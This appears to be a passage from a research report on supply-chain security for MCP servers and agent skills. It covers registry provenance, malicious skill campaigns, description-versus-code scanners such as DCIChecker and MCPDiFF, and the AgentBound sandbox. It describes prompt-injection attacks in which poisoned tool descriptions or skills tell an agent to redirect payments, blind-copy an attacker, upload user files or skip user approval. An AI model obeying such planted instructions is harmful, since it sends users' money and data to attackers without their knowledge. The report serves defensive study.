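Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that users approve for downloading pictures. Its operator later changes the code so that it also searches for financial documents and uploads them, but leaves the version number at 1.0. Their remedy is to include a hash of the server's API contract in the signed definition. The contract specifies which requests the server accepts and how it replies, and the hash reveals changes to it. However, the operator could start uploading documents without changing the contract, and the client must trust the operator that the server follows the contract.

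Another approach is to test the server's behaviour directly. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores a trusted tool's responses to a set of test inputs, then repeats a secret selection of the tests before later use. In an experiment with an agent whose tools had been secretly replaced, this reduced corrupted tasks from 15 to 9 out of 16. The team also monitored 59 tools on 16 published servers for eleven weeks. The responses of seven tools changed even though their versions were pinned, but this doesn't necessarily mean that anyone had tampered with them.

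Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this method cannot detect a leak that leaves the responses unchanged. The postmark-mcp server returned the same confirmation before and after the attack. Testing an email tool is also difficult in practice, because each realistic test sends an email.

### What registries require

According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the official registry stores each server's name, location and start-up instructions, but not its code, and verifies that the publisher controls the GitHub account or domain in the server's name. An npm package must contain the matching registry name, Model Context Protocol explains, so a publisher can't list someone else's package as their own. The software company StackOne adds that a remote server named after a domain must run on that domain.

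These checks concern identity, and the registry leaves code scanning to npm and similar services and to the marketplaces that reuse its data. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove malware, spam and broken servers, but not servers with security vulnerabilities. The policy advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". When the maintainers remove a server, they mark it as deleted, and each marketplace decides whether to drop it too.

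The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so a client can't use it to check whether a definition has changed. Kraishan examined all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026 and found no definitions in any of their 72,606 version records. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination without changing the identifiers that users rely on. In 370 cases, a server's remote address had moved to a different host. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

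These figures also suggest that asking users to approve every change, as ETDI does, would produce a great many requests. The developers of model-carrying code found that users gave up after about three prompts.

MCP ties approval to a tool's name. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) argues that clients should instead store a hash of the approved definition and ask for approval again if it changes, much as phones do when an updated app requests new permissions. A proposal to make servers publish a hash for every tool was still pending in May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026). Sharif (2026) submitted a separate proposal for signed definitions, *MCPS*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Both proposals would make changes to a definition easier to detect, but not changes to the code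 behind an unchanged definition.

### The case for provenance

One argument for provenance is accountability, which doesn't depend on proving that code is safe. A verified identity connects a harmful tool to everything else its publisher has released. That connection was useful even in the postmark-mcp case, where npm verified little about the publisher, phanpak. The account had 31 other packages, and Snyk advised users to check for them and consider removing them.

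Provenance can also expose impersonation without code analysis. The fake postmark-mcp was nearly identical to the real project, and its early versions were harmless, so even an expert who read them would have found nothing wrong. Checking who had published it could have revealed the deception on the first day, especially if Postmark had already published an official package or key for comparison.

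The remaining argument for verifying a tool's origin is that it helps with revocation. Once someone has identified a harmful release, others need an exact name for it to find and block it. OSV's entry gives the package name and the first malicious version, so a scanner can search thousands of computers for the package. Signed releases would identify the harmful code more precisely, and revoking a publisher's key could block all of its tools at once. But revocation works only after someone has discovered the harm, and only on clients that check for revocations.

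### Malicious skills in public registries

The field study *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much these arguments matter in practice. In January 2026, the team collected agent skills from two public registries. Neither registry vetted them, and a skill typically runs with all of the user's permissions. The team searched the skills for suspicious patterns, then ran the ones they flagged in isolated environments with fake passwords and keys. Two researchers independently reviewed each skill that behaved suspiciously when run.

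| Stage | Skills |
|---|---|
| Full collection | 98,380 |
| Suspicious text or code | 4,287 |
| Suspicious behaviour when run | 762 |
| Malicious, according to both reviewers | 157 |

The confirmed cases are 0.16% of the collection, but this is a lower bound. The team re-examined 413 of the unconfirmed suspicious skills and found that 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the 60-second tests. The study does not establish how many of these would have caused harm.

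One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1%). Each impersonated a different brand and used the same template, which included a promise never to transmit the user's credentials but also installed code from the attacker's server. A registry that required publishers to prove control of a brand's domain before using the brand's name could have stopped this campaign without any code review. That requirement would not have stopped a malicious publisher with an unfamiliar name.

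Other skills resembled postmark-mcp more closely. One copied a legitimate presentation skill and added three lines telling the agent to run a "backup" script that secretly uploaded the user's files. Another told the agent to blind-copy an attacker's address on emails with several recipients, without asking or telling the user. That instruction was in text that the model reads, so the extra address would have appeared in the agent's tool call, where the host could have shown it to the user. In postmark-mcp, the address appeared only in the server's code.

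Liu and colleagues reported all 157 skills, and the registries eventually removed them all. Larger campaigns followed elsewhere. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's count of more than 800 malicious skills that one campaign planted in ClawHub, another skill registry, about 20% of everything there. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 (86.3%) contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. A signature on such a skill would cover the instruction to install the prerequisite, but not the program that the user then downloads.

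## Two surveys of tools whose code does not match their descriptions

The postmark-mcp package was described as a tool for sending email, but its code also sent copies of the emails to a stranger. Comparing the description with the code could have exposed the attack without any evidence about the publisher. In 2026 two research teams wrote programs that automate this comparison, much as WHYPER and CHABADA did for Android apps, and applied them to thousands of published MCP servers. Both programs analyze the code without running it.

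### MCPDiFF

Li, Ma and colleagues reported the earlier survey in February 2026, in *Don’t believe everything you read*. Their program, MCPDiFF, first maps which functions in a server's code call which others. It treats any function that no other function calls as an entry point and follows the calls from there to build call chains. A language model then summarizes what each chain does and lists the features described in the project's README (its introductory page) and manifest files. Finally, MCPDiFF converts the summaries and the listed features into vectors (lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings) and uses them to measure how much of the code's behaviour the documentation covers.

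Suppose the documentation mentions only looking up user profiles, while the code has four entry points that look up, export, edit and delete them. The documentation then covers about 25% of the code's features. Li and colleagues were looking for concealed behaviour, so they did not lower the score when the documentation described a feature that the code lacked.

They applied MCPDiFF to 10,240 servers from three marketplaces.

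| Match between documentation and code | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| Mostly (80% to 100%) | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| Partial (40% to 80%) | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Rare (below 40%) | 314 | 3.1% |

The partial and rare matches make up 13.6% of the servers. Popular projects were not reliably better, judging by GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. Partial and rare matches made up 13.6% of servers with fewer than ten stars and 25% of those with at least 1,000 (26 of 105), although only two of those 26 were rare matches. Large projects may have more functions than a README can list.

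One mismatch Li and colleagues describe is in longport-mcp, a server for the stock-trading service Longport. Its documentation described access to Longport's programming interface but did not mention the functions `submit_order` and `cancel_order`, which let an agent place and cancel real trades. MCP Market's *Longport*, a marketplace page that probably describes the same server, doesn't mention trading either. However, Archestra's *LongPort MCP* describes a server that starts with the same command, `longport-mcp`, and lists creating, changing and cancelling orders among its features. That server also has a read-only setting. Li and colleagues do not specify which code they examined, so their finding may not apply to every server with that name.

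Their other examples are zerops-mcp and mcpx-py. The documentation for zerops-mcp described read-only access to GitHub, but its code could modify user information. The development framework mcpx-py has an undocumented function that can stop any process on the computer.

One weakness of MCPDiFF is that it analyses the README, which people read, while the model chooses tools by their names and descriptions. A trading tool missing from the README may still have a clear description, in which case only the user is misinformed. An entry point in the code may also not be a tool, and Li and colleagues do not establish that an agent could call the process-stopping function. They also did not compare MCPDiFF's results with human judgements, so its error rate is unknown.

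### A definition of mismatch

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) is a later survey of individual tools. It compares a tool's code, C, with everything the model receives about the tool, D, defined as its name, input format and description. D excludes annotations such as `readOnlyHint`.

Let F(D) be the functionality that the description claims and F(C) the functionality that the code provides. Let E(D) and E(C) be the claimed and actual effects on the tool's surroundings, such as changed files or transmitted data. A tool is inconsistent if

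F(D) ≠ F(C) or E(C) ⊈ E(D).

The symbol ⊈ means that something in the left-hand set is missing from the right-hand set. The condition on effects resembles the containment B ⊆ M in model-carrying code, with a description in place of the model. It applies in one direction only, so a description may include a deletion that the tool never carries out. Functionality has to match in both directions, so a tool that does less than described is also inconsistent.

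Shi and colleagues divide mismatches into seven subtypes, which they illustrate with variations on a file search.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed functionality | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file |
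| Ambiguous functionality | Process local files | Searches by name |
| Resource overconsumption | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk first |
| State mutation | Search local files by name | Gives every user full access to the folder first |
| Data leakage | Search local files by name | Also uploads the search term |

The first four subtypes concern functionality and the last three concern undeclared side effects. The two groups can overlap. For example, the tool that also searches cloud storage has to send the file name there, which could count as data leakage.

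The team found real tools in every category. One was described as providing local weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. Another was supposed to convert PDF files on the user's computer but uploaded them to an outside service. A third, described as a simple echo, returned the user's message with a secret key from the server's settings attached. A tool for a cryptocurrency exchange was described as asking for the user's explicit approval before placing an order, but its code placed the order immediately.

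### How DCIChecker judges a tool

The team's program, DCIChecker, covers only servers written in Python. It finds each tool's description and main function, then follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests, with their inputs where it can determine them. A fixed web address appears in the evidence, but an address that the server computes while running appears only as a placeholder. DCIChecker does not include the code of outside libraries, so a developer could hide harmful behaviour in one.

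A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the description with this bundle of code. Shi and colleagues found that the answer depended heavily on how they phrased the question, so they use two opposite prompts. The direct prompt tells the model that it specialises in finding *consistent* pairs of code and description, while the reverse prompt tells it that it specialises in finding *inconsistent* ones. Both prompts contain the seven subtypes, and the model must return an explanation, a score from 0 to 100 and, where relevant, a subtype.

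If the two answers give the same label, DCIChecker accepts it. If they differ, even only on the subtype, DCIChecker uses a third prompt to have the model arbitrate. The model must examine the code and description itself before considering the two explanations, then decide whether any alleged mismatch is significant or trivial. For example, if a weather tool also saves each city the user asks about, the model might accept the tool under the direct prompt because it does return the weather, but flag the saved history under the reverse prompt. Under the arbitration prompt, the model would then decide whether the saved history is a significant mismatch.

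Shi and colleagues compared the prompts on 400 real tools that they had labelled by hand.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt only | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Reverse prompt only | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The direct prompt alone missed more than half of the mismatches. The two prompts gave different labels for 153 of the 400 tools (38%), which suggests that prose descriptions leave a lot of room for interpretation.

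In the full survey, DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. Of these, 2,170 had no description, possibly because MCP's Python toolkit uses the comment at the top of a function if the developer does not write a description, and some developers write neither. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the remaining 17,030 tools (11.2%) as inconsistent. Of the servers, 775 (35%) had at least one inconsistent tool, and 183 accounted for 60% of all inconsistent tools. Tools on the same server often had the same kind of mismatch, perhaps because their developers reused code and documentation habits.

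Overclaimed functionality was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%, or about 473 tools, which is 2.8% of the tools that DCIChecker could check. For someone worried about hidden changes and leaks, 2.8% is more relevant than 11.2%. It is probably somewhat low, because each tool counts toward only one main subtype. The PDF converter, for instance, both overclaims and leaks data.

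### What the 97% recall measures

The team measured DCIChecker's reported recall of 97.5% on 400 labelled tools, half drawn from those it had flagged and half from those it had passed. In the full survey, DCIChecker passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged, so each miss in the sample represents far more tools than each correct detection. The recall figure therefore can't be read as the share of inconsistent tools that DCIChecker found in the survey.

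Shi and colleagues do not correct for this, but the published counts are enough to do so. The estimates in the last row below, and the recall calculated from them, are new to this report.

| | Flagged by DCIChecker | Passed by DCIChecker |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in the labelled sample | 200 | 200 |
| Inconsistent, according to reviewers | 192 (96%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| Checkable tools in the survey | 1,907 | 15,123 |
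| Estimated inconsistent tools | 1,831 | 378 |

In the sample, recall is 192 / (192 + 5) = 97.5%. In the survey, it is about

1,831 / (1,831 + 378) = 83%.

This estimate is uncertain because it depends on only five misses. Among the tools that DCIChecker passed, the 95% confidence interval for the share that are inconsistent is about 0.8% to 5.7%, which corresponds to recall between 68% and 94%. The correction does not affect precision, which is calculated only from flagged tools, but it also raises the estimated share of inconsistent tools from 11.2% to about 13%.

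The calculation depends on the reviewers' labels being correct. Two authors labelled each tool and a third resolved disagreements, but the paper does not report whether they knew DCIChecker's result, which could have influenced them.

Kraishan avoided this problem in the census of the MCP registry, which used a different scanner to look for security weaknesses. Kraishan found real issues in 2 of 120 files that the scanner had passed, and reported this miss rate without claiming a recall for the whole population.

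Labelling every item in a collection, whether or not the detector flagged it, also avoids the problem. *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this for the 500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub. Its detector had a precision of 86.5% and a recall of 86.9%. The detector looks for mismatches in both directions, and reports that a behaviour is missing only after it has finished searching the relevant parts of the package. Without this condition, its false reports of specific mismatches rose from 278 to 5,039.

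### Why the headline rates are not comparable

MCPDiFF's 13.6% and DCIChecker's 11.2% look like two measurements of the same problem, but they count different things.

| | MCPDiFF | DCIChecker |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Servers | Tools |
| Declaration | README and manifest files | Tool name, input format and description |
| Languages | Several | Python |
| Overclaiming | Ignored | Counted |
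| Threshold | Documentation covers less than 80% of the code's features | One mismatch that the model considers meaningful |
| Result | 13.6% of servers | 11.2% of checkable tools; 35% of servers have at least one |

If one of a server's 20 tools secretly uploads data, DCIChecker counts one inconsistent tool out of 20 and one affected server. MCPDiFF might give the same server a score of 95% and place it among the mostly matching ones. It might well have placed postmark-mcp there too, because one extra recipient would have barely changed the server's overall score. DCIChecker could not have checked postmark-mcp, because the package was written in JavaScript.

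The two teams also disagree about whether overclaiming, or describing functions the code lacks, matters. Li and colleagues ignore it, reasonably arguing that a function that does not exist cannot steal anything. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) counts overclaims and by default excludes undocumented functions as typically harmless. About two thirds of the 575 agent skills it studied still had at least one inconsistency.

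Fan and colleagues directly tested whether agents complete their tasks. They built 49 tasks, each requiring a part of a skill that contained an inconsistency. Three models attempted each task three times with the original skill and three times with a version in which the team had repaired only that inconsistency.

| Model | Average score, original skill | Average score, repaired skill | Runs in which the inconsistency led to failure |
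|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 87.7% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 70.7% | 79.2% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.0% | 89.3% | 12% |

The score is the share of automatic checks that the agent's work passed. The models read the skill in 97% of the runs, so the difference came from what they did afterwards. DeepSeek-V4-Flash often noticed the problem and worked around it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 more often followed the faulty instructions. Overclaims caused 41 of the 97 failures, more than any other type. The leading models of late 2026 are more capable than these three and may recover more often.

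An overclaim can also be a security problem. The exchange tool's description said it would ask for approval, but the code had no such step, and an agent might have skipped its own confirmation as a result. MCPDiFF's rule would not cover this missing safeguard. The direction of a mismatch is therefore a poor guide to its danger, and the subject of the false statement would be a more useful one.

*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) compared declared and actual capabilities in 49,943 skills, using a list of 29 capabilities such as reading files or sending data over a network. It reports that 80% of the skills deviated from their declarations. A footnote gives a rate of 91% when skills with the same name are counted separately and deviations that fit none of the paper's categories are included. Descriptions of skills, like those of Android apps, normally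 omit some capabilities, so this method almost inevitably produces a high rate.

### What other scanners detect

Shi and colleagues tested five other programs on the 197 inconsistent tools in their labelled sample and on 280 artificial ones, 40 for each subtype. They made the artificial tools by having a language model alter consistent ones and a person select the best results. They had no runnable version of MCPDiFF, so they rebuilt it from its paper.

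| Program | Main purpose | Real mismatches found (of 197) | Artificial mismatches found (of 280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCIChecker | Mismatches | 192 | 263 |
| MCPDiFF, rebuilt | Undocumented behaviour | 90 | 112 |
| Agent Scan | Risks in agent tools | 50 | 69 |
| Bandit | Insecure Python code | 34 | 58 |
| MCP-Shield | Risks in MCP servers | 21 | 8 |
| Semgrep | Insecure code | 5 | 12 |

The results for real tools are biased towards DCIChecker, because the team had used it to find 192 of the 197 mismatches in the sample. The artificial tools offer a fairer comparison, although they follow the same seven subtypes that DCIChecker's prompts describe. On these tools, MCPDiFF found 38 of 40 cases of data leakage but only 11 of 40 cases of overclaimed functionality, as one would expect from its design. DCIChecker did worst on ambiguous functionality, finding 26 of 40 cases. The other four programs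 were not built to find mismatches, so their low counts do not show that they perform their intended tasks badly.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms by the five other programs. A scanner that flagged every tool would have found all 197 mismatches. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports both missed detections and false alarms for scanners that look for malicious skills. Cisco's skill scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 benign ones. YARA, a program that searches files for known patterns, also caught 73 but flagged 49 benign skills. Adding a small language model to Cisco's scanner increased its false alarms to 40 and reduced the number of malicious skills it caught.

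Cisco's scanner would flag roughly 5,500 harmless skills and about 15 malicious ones out of every 10,000 in a registry with the share of malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed.

Scanners seldom agree on which skills to flag. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, and all three flagged only 468 (1.3% of those flagged), partly because they look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry had judged malicious and SkillSpector flagged 6.8%, while SkillSpector produced most of the warnings about merely suspicious skills. Blocking only the skills that all three flagged would reduce false alarms but miss most of the malicious skills.

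A scanner's reliability also varies with the type of problem. Kraishan checked 294 of the registry scanner's findings by hand and confirmed 56%. The scanner was right 93% of the time when it reported that a server did not specify exact versions of the software it depends on, which is visible in a single line. It was right only 17% of the time when it reported that an attacker could insert commands, because checking this requires following what the program later does with a piece of text. Judging whether a description is accurate also requires following what the code does with its data, so simple pattern matching is unlikely to work well for that task.

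Older results for malicious servers were also poor. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) generated 120 malicious servers covering 12 types of attack. The scanner mcp-scan detected four of them, all of which had poisoned tool descriptions.

### Mismatch and malice

Carelessness and deception can produce the same mismatch, as with Android apps, and Shi and colleagues deliberately leave intent out of their definition. The weather tool that looked up exchange rates, for example, may well have come from careless copying.

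Wu and colleagues used a set of rules and a language model to classify 163,754 deviations in agent skills by cause, and attributed 81.1% to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. Nobody checked these intent labels against human judgement, and the 81.1% includes about 8,000 cases that the classifier could not decide. The proportions also varied greatly with the kind of capability.

| Capability involved | Share of deviations classified as hostile |
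|---|---|
| Instructions that manipulate the agent | 96% |
| Passwords and keys | 56% |
| Network | 37% |
| Starting other programs | 12% |
| Files | 10% |

The figures for passwords and files suggest a sensible order for reviewing mismatches, even if the exact percentages are wrong. But the classifier's labels for whole skills call for caution, because it labelled 8.8% of them malicious, whereas Liu and colleagues confirmed only 0.16%. The registries differed and the lower figure is a minimum, but the gap is so large that the classifier probably also labelled many harmless skills malicious.

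Some malicious tools have code that matches their descriptions. The code of postmark-mcp would have matched if its description had stated that it sent a copy of every email to the developer's address. Similarly, a tool whose poisoned description includes an instruction for the agent to read a confidential file can have code that works exactly as described. Shi and colleagues therefore treat their check as an addition to defences against prompt injection.

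Mismatches can still help find malicious tools when combined with other evidence. Wu and colleagues gave a language model each skill along with a list of its declared and actual capabilities, and added a rule that flags certain dangerous combinations regardless of the model's output. This system found 28 of 44 malicious skills from real registries, while the same model given only the skill found 14. Its precision was lower, however, at 74% instead of 88%. The system found about 96% of artificial attacks, so tests made up mainly of such attacks overstate how well it would do in practice.

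Meng and colleagues used mismatches to decide which skills to test by running them. On a set of 84 malicious and 49 benign skills, their existing procedure found 42 malicious skills with one false alarm. When they also ran skills whose mismatches a language model had rated medium or high risk, they found 53, with two false alarms. A mismatch alone was never enough to classify a skill as malicious, so an outdated description delayed a harmless developer only by the length of one more test. ToolGuardian likewise treats a mismatch as one input to a policy.

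## AgentBound: a permission list enforced by a sandbox

A scanner can warn people about a mismatch, but anyone who installs the server anyway runs it with all their permissions. AgentBound, which Bühler and colleagues presented in July 2026, reduces those permissions. The developer lists the kinds of access a server needs, and the user narrows each one to particular folders or websites. A sandbox blocks all other access, whether or not the developer was honest.

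### From a general permission to a named folder

AgentBound's permission list, or manifest, is a short file that comes with the server and contains a brief description and a selection from 18 generic permissions, such as reading files, running commands, connecting to the internet or recording audio. To compile the 18, Bühler and colleagues collected 16 uses of agents from the research literature and matched them to Android permissions. They then dropped permissions that make sense only on a phone, such as body sensors, and added some for desktop computers, such as reading environment variables (settings passed to a program at startup, often including secret keys). They call the entries capabilities, but an entry only requests access.

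When the agent starts the server, the user turns the generic permissions into runtime permissions for specific resources. The documentation agent described earlier has two servers.

| Server | Generic permissions in the manifest | What the user approves |
|---|---|---|
| File server | `filesystem.read`, `filesystem.write` | Reading the source code folder and writing the README file |
| Fetch server | `network.client` | Connecting to the library's documentation site |

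The user cannot add access that the manifest leaves out. For example, if the agent requests environment variables for the file server, AgentBound aborts the run. A developer whose server always contacts the same website can put that address in the manifest in advance, but details that change between runs, such as the folder, need approval each time.

An attacker might rewrite a tool description to tell the model to empty every file it reads and send the contents to the attacker's website. The model may well obey, but the file server can't empty the source files because it has read-only access to them, and the fetch server can't send the contents to the attacker because it can only reach the documentation site. The attack could still empty the README, because the user made that file writable.

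### How the container blocks the rest

AgentBound runs each server in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and network settings. The container starts with no access to the user's data, and AgentBound adds the approved folders, as read-only or writable, and the approved environment variables. The server's code cannot open other files on the computer because they are absent from the container. Developers do not have to change their servers to use AgentBound.

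AgentBound restricts network access after the container has downloaded and installed the server's package. It looks up the IP addresses of the approved websites and allows connections only to those addresses. This limit is looser than the user may expect, because the user approves a URL but the firewall checks only the IP address. The server can therefore reach any page at that address, as well as any other website hosted there, and hosting companies often put many websites at one address.

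Bühler and colleagues implemented detailed limits only for files, environment variables and the network. Access to a camera or microphone is all or nothing, and finer control would require a separate trusted application.

### Manifests for 296 servers

Existing MCP servers lack these manifests, so the team had language models write them. They selected the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars in a large directory and obtained usable code for 296. GPT-5 mini examined each server's code and documentation and produced five draft manifests, with a reason for every permission. GPT-5 then merged the drafts, mainly by removing unnecessary permissions. Generating these manifests and a second set that used Android's own vocabulary cost $99.25 in total.

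| Permission | Share of the 296 manifests |
|---|---|
| Connect to the internet | 83.1% |
| Read environment variables | 79.6% |
| Read files | 74.1% |
| Write files | 49.3% |
| Accept incoming connections | 30.6% |

These shares imply that at least 57.2% of the manifests include permission both to read files and to connect to the internet (83.1 + 74.1 − 100), and at least 62.7% include permission both to access environment variables and to connect to the internet. Either pair is enough for a server to leak data. So for most popular servers, the manifest alone offers little protection, and much depends on which folders and websites the user approves.

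Bühler and colleagues used the second set of manifests to test whether AgentBound's vocabulary was missing anything. With Android's vocabulary, a few servers received permissions to read text messages or use a camera. These servers controlled a phone connected to the computer, which AgentBound covers with its permission to run commands. Bühler and colleagues conclude that their vocabulary covers everything real servers do. But it only describes access to a computer, not what a server does on an online service, so looking up a share price and buying the share both count as connecting to the internet.

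### What the 80.9% accuracy figure measures

Bühler and colleagues report that 80.9% of the generated manifests are correct. To get this figure, they posted manifests to the public issue pages of 96 servers and asked the developers to check them.

| Developers' response | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 74.0% |
| Accepted the manifest | 17 | 17.7% |
| Still discussing it | 4 | 4.2% |
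| Rejected it | 4 | 4.2% |

The calculation leaves out the silent developers and the open discussions:

17 / (17 + 4) = 81%.

With only 21 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 92%, even if the developers who replied were typical. Counting the four manifests still under discussion as wrong would lower the figure to 68%.

Most of the criticism was about excessive access. One developer objected to the permission to read files because the server only contacted online services. Another wanted access to only specific environment variables, which AgentBound does ask the user to specify at runtime. No developer reported a missing permission, so the paper puts recall at 100%. However, some of the approvals were very brief, and a developer is more likely to notice a strange entry in a list than a missing one.

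The team's comparison suggests that permissions were missing. Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the 96 servers, 24 each, and compared them with the generated ones. The handwritten and generated manifests were identical for 28 servers (58%). No server had two handwritten manifests, so it is unclear how often the researchers would have disagreed with each other.

The team also counted individual permissions. The generated manifests matched the human ones on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, or 96.4%. (The 816 decisions assume 17 permissions per server although the vocabulary has 18, perhaps because the team treated writing and deleting files as one.) Of the 29 differences, 23 were omissions from the generated manifests and 6 were additions. If T is the number of permissions in both versions, then

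precision = T / (T + 6) and recall = T / (T + 23).

Precision must therefore be higher than recall, whatever T is. But Bühler and colleagues report a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.96. They may have swapped the labels for omissions and additions, since elsewhere they describe omissions as rare. Swapping the labels back would make recall higher than precision, but no single value of T would give both reported scores. A precision of 0.94 would require T to be about 360, while a recall of 0.96 would require about 144. The reported scores might be averages across individual servers, which could explain the mismatch.

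If the generated manifests contained about four permissions each, the 48 manifests would have roughly 192 permissions, 186 of them correct, giving a precision of about 97% and a recall of about 89%. On the same assumption, an empty manifest for every server would have matched about 74% of the decisions, so the 96.4% is less impressive than it looks.

A permission missing from the manifest makes a legitimate server fail when it needs that access, while an unnecessary permission lets a harmful server request access it has no reason to have. If the published counts are right, the generated manifests are more likely to break a server than to endanger its user.

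### Attack tests

The team first wrote a server that steals the user's private login key, and ran it under three settings. They then tested four servers from a public collection of attacks.

| Server | What it tries to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Key thief, no sandbox | Read the key and send it away | Succeeds |
| Key thief, no network access | The same | Reads the key but cannot send it |
| Key thief, full sandbox | The same | Cannot read the key |
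| Google Maps server | Connect to the attacker's address instead of Google's | Blocked |
| Weather server | Connect to a different address | Blocked |
| Time server | Redirect cryptocurrency payments | Not blocked |
| WeChat server | Let an attacker insert database commands (SQL injection) | Not blocked |

The maps server's code builds the attacker's address from numeric character codes, so a search of the code for suspicious addresses would not find it. The firewall still blocks the connection because the user approved only Google's address.

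The time server's attack needs only its tool description, which contains an instruction for the model to redirect any payment made with another server's wallet tool to the attacker's account. When the user asks for a transfer, the wallet server contacts its usual payment service with that account as the recipient. Both servers stay within their permissions, and AgentBound has no rule about recipients. The commands injected into the WeChat server also stay within its permissions, because they use the database access the server needs to work.

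Ten more servers came from a public set of security exercises. AgentBound blocked seven of the attacks, though one of these combined several methods, and the result depended on which method the attacker used. It failed to block two attacks that only manipulated the model and one that revealed access tokens in an error message. In total, it blocked nine of the 14 public attacks (64%).

Bühler and colleagues say that AgentBound stops all attacks that target system resources and go beyond the permitted boundaries. This is close to true by definition, since an attack that needs only permitted access does not cross a boundary. The 64% depends on the mix of exercises, so it isn't a reliable estimate for real attacks. The team wrote the manifests for those ten servers by hand during testing, and a single tester approved the runtime permissions. A user who did not know about the attacks might have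 approved more.

The sandbox adds little delay. Across five servers, startup took 89 to 321 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 181 to 433 longer on a Linux machine, excluding package downloads and installation. After that, each operation, such as reading a file or fetching a page, took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on the Mac and 0.29 longer on Linux, far less than an agent usually waits for each response from the model.

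### Why a mismatch matters less

In AgentBound's container, undeclared access to files or the network fails. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) calls this property capability confinement. The container would block uploads from the PDF converter that was supposed to work on the user's computer but sent files to an outside service, unless the converter's manifest included a network permission. In that case, the user would have to approve an unfamiliar website, which is at least a reason for suspicion.

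In terms of model-carrying code, the sandbox enforces B ⊆ M for access to resources, and nobody needs to analyse the code first. But the guarantee is weaker than an automaton's, because AgentBound cannot cut off a server's network access once the server opens a private file.

Enforcement also changes which mistakes developers make. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 agent skills. A skill's developer can list tools that the agent may use without asking, but the list does not prevent the skill from using other tools. Of the 770 skills with such a list, 59% had lists that understated what the skill could do and 39% had lists that overstated it, with some doing both. Earlier studies of phone apps and browser extensions, where undeclared access fails, found that developers mostly asked for too much. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack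 of enforcement for skills. Their results come from a scanner made by Metano Labs, where three of them work, and no outside party checked the scanner.

If AgentBound were widely used, developers would have a reason to request too many permissions, because a missing permission breaks their server while an extra one has no downside for them. Reviewers would then need to look less for hidden access and more for access that a server does not need.

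Some mismatches would remain dangerous under AgentBound. The documentation for longport-mcp mentioned access to a stock-trading service but not the functions that place and cancel orders. Those functions presumably contact the same service as the ones that look up prices, so the same permission would allow both.

### Misuse of granted permissions

AgentBound would not have stopped the postmark-mcp attack, because the server needed its connection to Postmark to send any email. Postmark's computers sent the extra copies, so no container on the user's machine could have intercepted them.

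*Aegis OS* (2026) gives a similar example with GitHub. An agent holds a key that works only with GitHub's own address, but it can still copy private code into a public post on GitHub, where the attacker can read it. Approving each call separately does not necessarily prevent this. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) notes that permissions for single calls do not show whether an ordinary input to an approved destination contains sensitive content.

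More detailed permissions help with some of these cases. AgentBound gives permissions to a whole server, so a tool that should only read files can also use the network if another tool on the same server needs it. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a lighter sandbox that can run each tool call as a separate process with its own policy. Its rules can also restrict the type of web request and the path on the website, so a policy could allow an agent to read from GitHub but not to create public posts there. Such a policy would not block the redirected payment, where the website and the type of request are legitimate and only the recipient is wrong.

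Someone has to write another rule for every refinement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about its programming agent, calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

### When users stop reading the prompts

AgentBound relies on the user to choose sensible folders and websites, but people often approve such requests without much thought. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

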